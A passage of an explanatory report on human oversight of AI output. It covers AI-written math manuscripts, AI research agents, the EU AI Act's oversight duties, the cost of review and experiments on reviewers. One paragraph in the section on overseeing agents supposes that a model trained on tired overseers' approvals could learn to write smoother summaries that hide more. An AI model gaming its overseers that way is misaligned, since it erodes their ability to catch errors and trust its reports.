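On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by one unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI said some of the others could contain issues and promised to fix them quickly. A company representative said about half the work was published without full verification.

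OpenAI made the first corrections in less than a day. It withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 more, some of them to repair proofs. Lean catches this sort of mistake because the faulty step would fail. Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) credits outside experts.

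Infobae also reports the views of mathematicians who have looked at the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were so poor that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Michael Douglas of Harvard, however, said the release had begun a new era for mathematics.

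Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean verification. Lean could not have picked out the seven, because it accepts any valid formal proof, however unimportant the theorem.

Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports the response of Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems. He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. The announcement would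 have been wrong even if all of those solutions had passed Lean.

### Two research papers without a theorem

Most research has no theorem to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first question was whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's internal numbers. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what the agents wrote.

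The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1.

Nobody gave the papers to non-specialists, so the right-hand column below is an inference about what a reader would have needed:

| Fault | What a reader needed to see it |
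|---|---|
| Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and the personas paper had no figures in its main text | The conference rules |
| The writing was dense and heavily hedged | Patience, and enough confidence to blame the paper |
| The detector paper went from a few failed signals to the claim that none could work | Logic, and some idea of what else one could try |
| The traits in the personas paper looked hand-picked | Knowledge of what a fair selection would include |
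| The detector paper added little to earlier work | Knowledge of that work |

The conference could have rejected both papers unread for exceeding the page limit. But length is the easiest fault to fix, and a shorter paper with some figures would have had the same weak experiments. The bad writing is harder for an outsider to interpret, because a non-specialist expects to be confused, while an expert who can't follow a paper in her own field has reason to suspect the paper.

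AI reviewers could have alerted such a reader that something was wrong, but a non-specialist would not have been able to tell which objections mattered. The agents' own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds of revision. It noticed the leap in the detector paper, objecting that six failed statistics do not show that no statistic would work. But the AI reviews mixed fatal problems with minor ones, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. The reviews also aren't evidence that AI recognises good research, since a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times.

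Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own preferred approach to each question. Experts also often disagree about research. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the committees differed on about a quarter of the decisions. But the two AI-written papers do not seem to have been borderline, and many of the same failures appeared when the researchers repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, although stronger models may do better.

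### Is checking easier than producing?

Osano argues that overseeing AI's mathematics takes little skill only where a "bounded" check exists. Suppose a model says that x = 3 solves x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0. Putting 3 into the equation gives 27 − 54 + 33 − 6 = 0, so a student who could never have solved it can confirm the answer. (The check doesn't reveal that 1 and 2 are solutions too.)

Other checks are "unbounded". If a model describes a growing population with an exponential curve, the student can't check by substitution whether the curve should level off instead. Osano holds that judging this takes about as much competence as building the model, and often more, since it can be harder to notice a plausible error than to avoid making one. He says the same of judging whether a step in a proof is valid.

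As evidence he cites Selden and Selden (2003), who found that undergraduates can be poor at deciding whether an argument proves a theorem, and may judge it by its format and symbols instead of its logic. This shows that weak students are also weak at checking proofs, but it does not show that checking takes as much skill as proving. The students may have lacked the skill for either task, even if the two require quite different levels of skill.

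The counter-argument is that finding a proof means choosing among many possible approaches, while a reader only has to follow the one on the page. The Navier–Stokes proof supports this. The question had remained unsettled after decades of work, yet two weeks after the announcement, the mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was correct. The Lean version probably helped. These readers were specialists, so checking the proof still required a lot of mathematical knowledge, but not the ability to discover it.

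Osano's claim is therefore too strong for the steps of a proof, and it is weaker still once someone has written the proof in Lean, because checking a step is then as bounded as putting 3 into an equation. Judging whether the theorem matches what its author meant, and whether it was worth proving, remains unbounded.

His claim fits the two AI papers much better. To see that the personas agent had picked easy traits, a reader has to know what harder ones would look like, which is a large part of knowing how to design the experiment. Even so, Kirgis and colleagues estimated that grading took days, whereas the original authors had spent months on their research. Checking was easier in that it took less time, but the grader does not seem to have needed much less knowledge. Yamada came to a similar view about the competence students need to correct neural translations.

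If unbounded checks take that much competence, people who hand over the work too early may never acquire it. Osano cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand secondary school students. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better in practice sessions than students who never had it, but worse in a later exam taken without it. A version of the tutor that gave hints and withheld answers did not lead to worse exam results. This was one short study, and the exam tested whether students could solve problems, not whether they could catch a model's mistakes.

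Osano advises students to delegate only what they can verify themselves. This is sensible for modelling and research design, but it would rule out too much for proofs if verifying meant following every step. A mathematician who understands how a theorem and its definitions are stated in Lean can safely accept a proof that Lean has checked, even if she could not have written or followed it.

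## The EU AI Act's demand for competent overseers

Osano's advice leaves students to judge what they are competent to check. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes organisations responsible for that judgement in some uses of AI at work. It requires anyone using a high-risk AI system to have competent people oversee it, but does not state outright whether those people must know the subject the system deals with.

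Suppose a hospital buys software that uses a language model to summarise and rank applications for a nursing post involving patients on ventilators. One summary contains the true statement that the applicant's CV does not mention ventilators, and the software ranks her near the bottom. But she spent two years in intensive care, where nurses routinely look after ventilated patients. A senior nurse would probably see at once that the ranking is wrong, while a personnel officer might not.

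### What overseers must know

The Act calls the software company the provider and the hospital the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14* puts its duties on the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build in oversight measures, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

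The provider must also enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things. The Act does not distinguish between knowledge of the machine, the procedure and the domain, so the second column is an interpretation:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Knowledge it calls for | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies | Machine, and sometimes domain | The model may not infer experience that a CV leaves unstated |
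| Remain aware of automation bias | Machine, and her own habits | A low rank may colour how she reads an application |
| Interpret the output correctly | Machine, and often domain | A CV can omit ventilators although the applicant has used them |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Procedure for how, domain for when | She may move the applicant up, but has to see a reason to |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Procedure | She knows how to halt the ranking |

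Much of this concerns the machine and the procedure, which a provider can teach in a manual or a short course. But words such as "correctly interpret" also require domain judgement. The personnel officer understands the sentence about ventilators but doesn't know how little she can learn from it about a nurse from intensive care, and a provider can hardly teach her that by improving the screen.

Article 14 expressly mentions competence only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each confirm it separately. They have something definite to compare, such as two photographs. The law can waive the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases where it would be disproportionate.

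Article 26(2) sets the general rule on competence. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act does not list what competence is necessary. A sensible reading is that it depends on the job, so someone who can't read a scan should not be the only person overseeing software that does. However, the Act's preamble says that the necessary competence includes, in particular, an adequate level of AI literacy, and it doesn't mention knowledge of the field. By comparison, the translation industry's standard for post-editors expressly requires them to understand the subject of the text.

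Article 26 also requires some knowledge of procedure. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. The requirement that overseers have authority matters too. The Australian home-care assessors, for example, could not correct their assessment tool.

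Article 4 deals with AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and make them aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This is mostly knowledge of AI itself. Employers must consider their staff's existing education and experience when they decide what to do about literacy, but Article 4 doesn't require them to employ people who know the field where the AI is used.

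### Which systems the duties cover

The Act separates AI from rule-based automation much as the common claim about oversight does. Its definition of AI covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, and the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The shop's refund program would therefore fall outside the Act, and Robodebt's averaging and Horizon's bookkeeping probably would have too, despite the harm they did.

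Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan, as well as safety components in transport and robot-assisted surgery. It also states that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. These duties would not normally cover a lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot, the shop with its refund letters, or most translators and programmers. Medical software can be high-risk if it is part of a regulated medical device.

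Article 4 applies to AI systems at every level of risk. The shop would therefore have to address its staff's AI literacy, though the Act would not require it to assign a competent overseer to the letters. A customer who uses a chatbot at home has no duty under any of the three articles, because the Act does not treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

An organisation that uses a general-purpose generative tool for a high-risk purpose can itself become the provider of a high-risk system, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). If the hospital's personnel officer used an ordinary chatbot to build an agent that sifts job applications, the hospital might have to meet Article 14's design requirements for a model it did not build and can't inspect.

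An AI system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. But the Act exempts some systems that carry out only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks.

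### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

None of the high-risk duties apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. Article 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months respectively.

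The Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards and late national arrangements as reasons why compliance had become harder than expected. The Commission had wanted to link the new start date to when the standards were ready, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the final law sets fixed dates instead. The duties could therefore begin before all the standards exist. According to Data Protection Report, only three draft standards were available for public comment in May 2026, covering risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, and most of the others were still in preparation.

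The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26(2) unchanged but weakened Article 4. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A&O Shearman calls this an "obligation of means", a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve a given result. According to the Omnibus's preamble, stricter duties would not suit every organisation and would create an additional burden, particularly for smaller companies.

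This affects the shop more than the hospital. Article 26(2) will still require the hospital's overseer to be competent, whatever Article 4 requires of her colleagues. But where Article 4 is the only one of the three that applies, the law no longer sets even a vague minimum for what staff must know about AI.

The Commission has not yet explained in any detail what competent oversight means. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only the classification of systems, with guidance on compliance to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission had planned further guidelines for 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers, but neither set seems to have appeared by mid-November. Meanwhile, organisations can consult national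 material such as the *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says how to provide this oversight, how to enforce it or who the overseer is. She overstates the problem with enforcement, since the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for companies that breach Article 26. She is more persuasive about who does the job. She writes that some companies dismissed experienced staff to pay for AI and now hire them back as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software that replaced them. She does not show how common this is, but a company that has dismissed its experts will find it harder to appoint a competent overseer.

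### The older rule on automated decisions

IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes Cornelia Kutterer, an AI researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, who suggests that organisations planning oversight can take cues from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person must still be able to get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

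Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 of the GDPR does not distinguish between rule-based automation and AI. A European scheme that issued debts as Robodebt did would at least raise the question of whether Article 22 applied.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid the article by adding a person who routinely applies the machine's result. Oversight counts as human involvement only if it is meaningful rather than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

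The decision is probably still solely automated if the hospital's personnel officer simply rejects everyone in the bottom half of the ranking, but probably not if she reads the applications and can move people up or down. The guidelines do not specify the competence she needs, but she will have trouble using her authority in the ventilator case if she doesn't know what intensive care nurses do.

The EU's Court of Justice limited another way of avoiding the rule in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan. This can be true even if a bank employee formally signs the refusal.

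Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the restriction in Article 22 of the GDPR, so an organisation gains by overstating what its reviewer does. It gains nothing by this under the AI Act, because a high-risk system remains high-risk however much people are involved. The GDPR's test has the advantage of depending on what the reviewer actually does. An authority could ask how long she spends on each case and how often she changes the result. But these figures can mislead, since some of the doctors in Biro's experiment edited a draft and still left its dangerous error in place.

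### Ben Green's objection

All of these rules assume that a suitable person can do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight and argued that, contrary to this assumption, the evidence shows people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies assign to them.

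Green's second objection is that a rule people can't follow may be worse than no rule. It falsely reassures people about a faulty system, so a government may adopt software it would otherwise have rejected. It also lets the vendor and the agency avoid responsibility. If the nursing applicant complained, for example, the software company could say that the hospital's overseer should have caught the mistake.

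Green would therefore put the main burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and present evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review both through a democratic process. The hospital would have to show that its overseers find wrongly ranked applicants, and appointing someone with suitable training would not be enough.

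Legal scholar Melanie Fink applies this criticism to the AI Act in *Human Oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act* (2025). The problem arises in the clause on automation bias, which requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. People can be aware of a bias and still be subject to it. Faulty diagnostic advice, for example, still misled physicians who had completed AI training.

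It is also hard to tell whether an overseer meets the standard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that there are no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective, whether overseers recognise automation bias, or whether they understand a system's limitations well enough. A hospital could train and certify its personnel officer without anyone knowing whether she catches more errors as a result.

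One reply to Green is that Article 14 doesn't rely on the overseer alone. It treats oversight as a way to address risks that may persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and risk management. Article 26(2) also requires that overseers have authority and support, which many lack. This reply answers the objection that the Act leaves everything to one person, but it doesn't address the concern that she may fail at her part.

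Green's claim about people's abilities also seems too general. Human checking helped in several of the cases above, such as when professional translators corrected machine drafts and when officers examined mismatched welfare records before Robodebt. Margondai and colleagues discuss a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, most of which predate today's language models. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people alone did better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both. The experiments mostly tested simple systems and their results varied widely, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that the overseer's competence in the task itself matters, and the Act does not define that competence.

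### Overseeing agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that oversight becomes even harder with agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. The overseer has to follow a rapid stream of plans and actions and approve some as they arise. Each decision requires a task expert's knowledge, and after enough requests she may approve them without much thought. The paper notes that governance frameworks describe what she must be able to do but contain little about whether she realistically can do it.

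It also argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that continued use of AI weakens the abilities that supervision needs. The evidence for this is uneven. The paper cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. As Margondai and colleagues note, that study had 54 participants, has not been peer reviewed and has drawn a published criticism of its analysis. A more practical worry is that companies may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model. If tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, the model could learn to write smoother summaries that hide more.

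The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper accepts that these help, but points out that users rarely study them closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or make people trust the system too much. A third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that nobody has shown such systems are coming, and that laws require human oversight now.

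These replies are reasonable, but the paper has no experiment showing that people who oversee agents get worse at it over time. Its suggested remedies are more immediately useful because they give organisations specific steps to take under the Act's vague wording. An overseer could record her own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, and regularly do the task without AI to keep up her skill. Organisations could assign the role only to people with the expertise to evaluate the output, a condition that Article 26(2) does not spell out.

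They could also plant known errors in the output and count how many the overseer catches. This would produce some of the evidence Green wants, although the paper warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results. Planting a misspelt name would test whether the personnel officer is paying attention, but testing whether she can judge a nurse's experience requires errors like the one about ventilators, written by someone who knows nursing.

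## The economics of checking AI output

A hospital that has a senior nurse review AI-ranked job applications pays for her time on every application she reads, whereas a reviewer may need to check a written rule only once.

Suppose an audit of a rule-based program takes 20,000 minutes, about two months of one person's working time. If the program then makes 100,000 decisions, the audit works out to 0.2 minutes per decision, and if it makes a million, 0.02 minutes. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each of 100,000 generated letters needs 25,000 hours, and each further letter takes another 15 minutes. These figures are illustrative, but they show why case-by-case review can use up the time a machine saves, while an audit like the one Robodebt needed would have taken very little time per debt.

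An audit doesn't always save time. Reading every decision would take less time than the audit if there were fewer than about 1,330. Some rules, such as the drug-interaction alerts, also leave a decision for a person to make in each case.

Sampling costs far less than reading everything. If a lawyer spends 100 hours reading 400 of the 100,000 letters, chosen at random, and finds serious errors in 40, the true error rate is probably between 7% and 13%. The shop can use this result to decide whether the model is good enough, or whether a new version is better than the old one. But roughly 10,000 letters probably have serious errors, and she has identified only 40 of them. If many of the errors share a recognisable feature, such as the same false sentence about legal rights, a program can search the remaining letters for it. Otherwise somebody has to read those letters to find the errors.

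### When checking pays

The expected cost of giving a task to a model and having a person check the result is

c + p·d·r + p·(1 − d)·L

Here c is the cost of reviewing one output, p is the chance that it contains an error, and d is the share of errors the reviewer catches. Repairing a caught error costs r, and a missed error causes a loss of L.

In this hypothetical example, reviewing an output takes 15 minutes of staff time, and doing the task by hand takes 60. One output in ten contains an error. An expert catches 90% of errors and a novice 30%. Repairing an error takes 40 minutes, and missing one does harm equivalent to losing 1,000 minutes of staff time.

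| Who checks | Review | Repairs | Missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 15 | 3.6 | 10 | 28.6 |
| Novice | 15 | 1.2 | 70 | 86.2 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Delegation costs less than half as much as doing the task by hand if the expert reviews the output. It costs more than doing the task by hand if the novice does, although both reviewers spend 15 minutes. In this example, a reviewer has to catch about 57% of errors before delegation saves anything.

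A professional qualification does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch errors. The average doctor in Biro's experiment missed about two thirds of the errors planted in draft messages, so on that test qualified physicians performed much like the novice in the table. Yamada's students, who were not training to be translators, corrected 68% of the major errors in the neural system's output.

Mechanical checks can do more for an organisation that has only a novice. Suppose a program takes one minute to find half of all errors, including every error the novice would have caught. Using the program without the novice takes 53 minutes per task, which is less than working by hand. Adding the novice adds 15 minutes and catches no more errors. If the expert would have caught every error the program finds, the program saves money only by shortening her reading.

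The formula assumes that work done by hand has no errors, that reviewers waste no time "correcting" output that was right, and that an expert's minute costs the same as a novice's. Doubling the cost of the expert's time for review and repairs would raise her total to 47.2, still below 60.

As models improve, review becomes harder to justify. The expert's review saves an average of p·d·(L − r) minutes and takes c, so with these figures it is worth doing only while more than about 1.7% of outputs contain errors. At an error rate of 1%, the average total is 16.4 minutes with her review and 10 minutes if the output is sent unread, so an organisation would do better on average by not checking. Review is still worthwhile at that error rate if a missed error would be catastrophic. With a loss of 100,000 minutes per missed error, the average total would be 1,000 minutes if the output were sent unread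 and about 115 with the expert's review.

### When there is too much to read

A reviewer with more work tends to spend less time on each item, which lowers the share of errors she catches. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. Promoted examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid on average. Similarly, reviewers at the software company that He and colleagues studied commented on a smaller share of changes as the number of changes rose.

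Naito argues that hiring more reviewers does not delay a backlog for long if the work keeps growing. A total load that grows by 30% a year doubles in 2.6 years, so doubling the number of reviewers postpones the day they fall behind by only that long. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by 11.4 years. He therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review.

Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting. But one month does not establish a growth rate, and Naito describes his limit on review capacity as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The limit also applies only where outsiders can submit as much as they like, so the shop can avoid the problem by generating no more letters than its staff can check.

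### Paying for vigilance

Even when review is worth its cost, the reviewer may approve letters without reading them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that paying for careful review becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

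Suppose the shop pays a reviewer for every letter that turns out to be correct. Reading a letter carefully costs her £3 worth of effort and catches 90% of errors. If the model makes a mistake in 10% of letters, careful reading raises the chance of a correct letter by nine percentage points. She therefore needs at least £33 per correct letter to make the effort worthwhile. When the error rate falls to 1%, careful reading adds only 0.9 points, and the payment has to rise to £333. The shop pays this for nearly every letter, including the ones that were already correct.

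Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because errors are just as rare in the sample as in the rest of the output. Yin and colleagues show that when pay is proportional to accuracy, it has to grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. A more complex scheme might slow this growth, but if pay depends only on accuracy, it still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

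Their solution is to plant errors and pay a bonus for catching them. If the shop plants an error in 5% of letters and pays £67 for each one the reviewer finds, careful reading earns her about £3 per letter on average, however good the model is. This works only if she can't tell planted errors from real ones, so the shop, like the hospital, needs someone who knows the subject to write the planted errors. Somebody also has to remove any planted errors she misses before the letters go out.

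In these models, reviewers make an effort only when it is financially worthwhile. Real reviewers may also care about their customers, their reputation or the risk of a lawsuit, so the payments in the example are probably far too high. According to a Knowledge at Wharton summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The summary, which Knowledge at Wharton says was partly AI-generated, offers no measurements to support this.

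According to the same summary, instead of paying for vigilance, a rational manager might delay adopting the AI, use it without review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary also suggests a more attractive option, using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. A reviewer who knew that the model always calculated refunds correctly but often made mistakes about the law could spend her 15 minutes on the legal sentences.

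### "Falling asleep at the wheel"

The best-known experiment on whether better AI makes people less careful is Dell'Acqua's recruiter study, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which Margondai and colleagues describe. It starts from a simple model in which a recruiter can accept the machine's suggestion or make the effort to find the right answer, and she makes the effort only when the suggestion leaves enough doubt. A more accurate machine leaves less doubt, so she checks less often and misses some errors she would otherwise have caught. In the model, joint accuracy is perfect with a useless machine, because she checks everything, and with a perfect machine, because she doesn't need to check, but it is lower in between.

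To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a job that needed mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice, and the other 32 counted.

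The table adds the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters who worked alone:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions correct | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score including confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Suggestions followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, and they followed the AI's suggestions much less often.

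The effect on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p about 0.5). The weaker AI did better only on the score that also counted how confident recruiters were, and that result was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

The results also don't quite fit the paper's title. A recruiter who accepted every suggestion from the 85% AI without checking any would have been right 85% of the time, about ten points more than the recruiters who actually used it. They followed most of its suggestions but evidently overruled too many good ones. The experiment is good evidence that people make less effort with a better machine, but it gives employers little reason to buy a worse one.

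The effect of experience depended on the AI's accuracy. With the 75% AI, recruiters who said they had considerable experience gained about three points over working alone, while the others gained almost nothing. With the near-perfect AI, the experienced recruiters gained 11 points and the inexperienced ones 17. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experts being more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the AI is often wrong but hurts when it is nearly always right.

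These recruiters supervised yes-or-no predictions. Unlike the Boston consultants who used GPT-4, they could also compare their own judgement with a known accuracy rate. Generated text might make people more careless because it reads well, or less careless because they have more to read.

### What happens when people and AI work together

The recruiters' failure to improve on the better AI fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

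Some later papers overstate this result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), for example, says that the teams did worse than "either alone". But if a person gets 70% right, an AI 80%, and the two together 76%, the combination does worse than the better of the two but still improves on the person. An employer that can't legally or safely let the AI decide alone would still want to use the combination. The mistake also shows that human writing can contain plausible errors, since only a reader who knew the original study would be likely to notice it.

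Results varied widely around the average. According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI were more promising in tasks that involved creating content. They also tended to succeed where people were better than the AI at the task, which should encourage expert reviewers as long as they remain better. Once the model is better, a reviewer has to know when to leave its output unchanged, and the recruiters were bad at that.

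According to the Living Library, the meta-analysis covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the search ended about seven months after ChatGPT's release. Margondai and colleagues report that 97.7% of the variation in results comes from differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how a particular lawyer will do with a particular model. Still, it refutes the assumption that adding a person to a good system must improve it.

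### How people check

There is still little research on how people check generated output outside experiments. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked results at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. About a quarter of the 890 said they compared the output with other sources, such as websites found through a search engine.

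People may overstate how often they check, and three of the researchers work for Google, which sells generative AI. Even so, the answers give some idea of why people skip the check. One respondent wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Others checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the results, which is what Bainbridge expected of people who watch a machine that usually works.

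Eleven per cent said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues recognise that this habit fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot. It works better for people who know the subject, because more errors look suspicious to them. Rudge found the invented references in Deloitte's report this way.

Respondents disliked general warnings that AI can make mistakes, perhaps because most of them already knew this. They preferred instructions to verify the result, and some wanted to know exactly how. A provider can easily tell users to look up a citation, but it is much harder to explain to a user without legal training how to check whether a refund letter has left out a customer's rights.

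### Whether better displays help

A better display might make reviews faster or help the reviewer catch more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested both possibilities with an AI agent that browses the web for its user. The agent records its plan and actions in a log that the user can read afterwards.

In a first study, 12 employees of a large technology company worked with the ordinary log and missed small but important errors. Ten of the 12 attempts to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the participant believed a log entry that three items had gone into a shopping basket, but the basket held only two.

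The researchers then tried three kinds of summary on another 12 people. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a list of the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A summary can show that the agent visited the right website but omit that it read the wrong price.

For the final study, the researchers built a display that showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. The 12 participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. The study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

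In the cost formula, this display reduced c but barely changed d. If it shortened the expert's review from 15 minutes to 10, the expert's cost of delegation would fall from 28.6 to 23.6. The novice's would fall only to 81.2, because most of it comes from missed errors. The novice might also defend his wrong answers more firmly.

Kelley and colleagues cite other experiments with better results, in which warnings, visible reasoning and tools that guide users through verification often improved error detection or speed. The aquarium task suggests that a display might help most when users can check an assumption without special knowledge. For example, someone who sees that the agent assumed a two-year-old needs a ticket can check the aquarium's prices. But a display can't list an assumption that neither the agent nor its designer has identified, such as one about the shop's unwritten rule on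 discounts.

### Which jobs come to need more expertise

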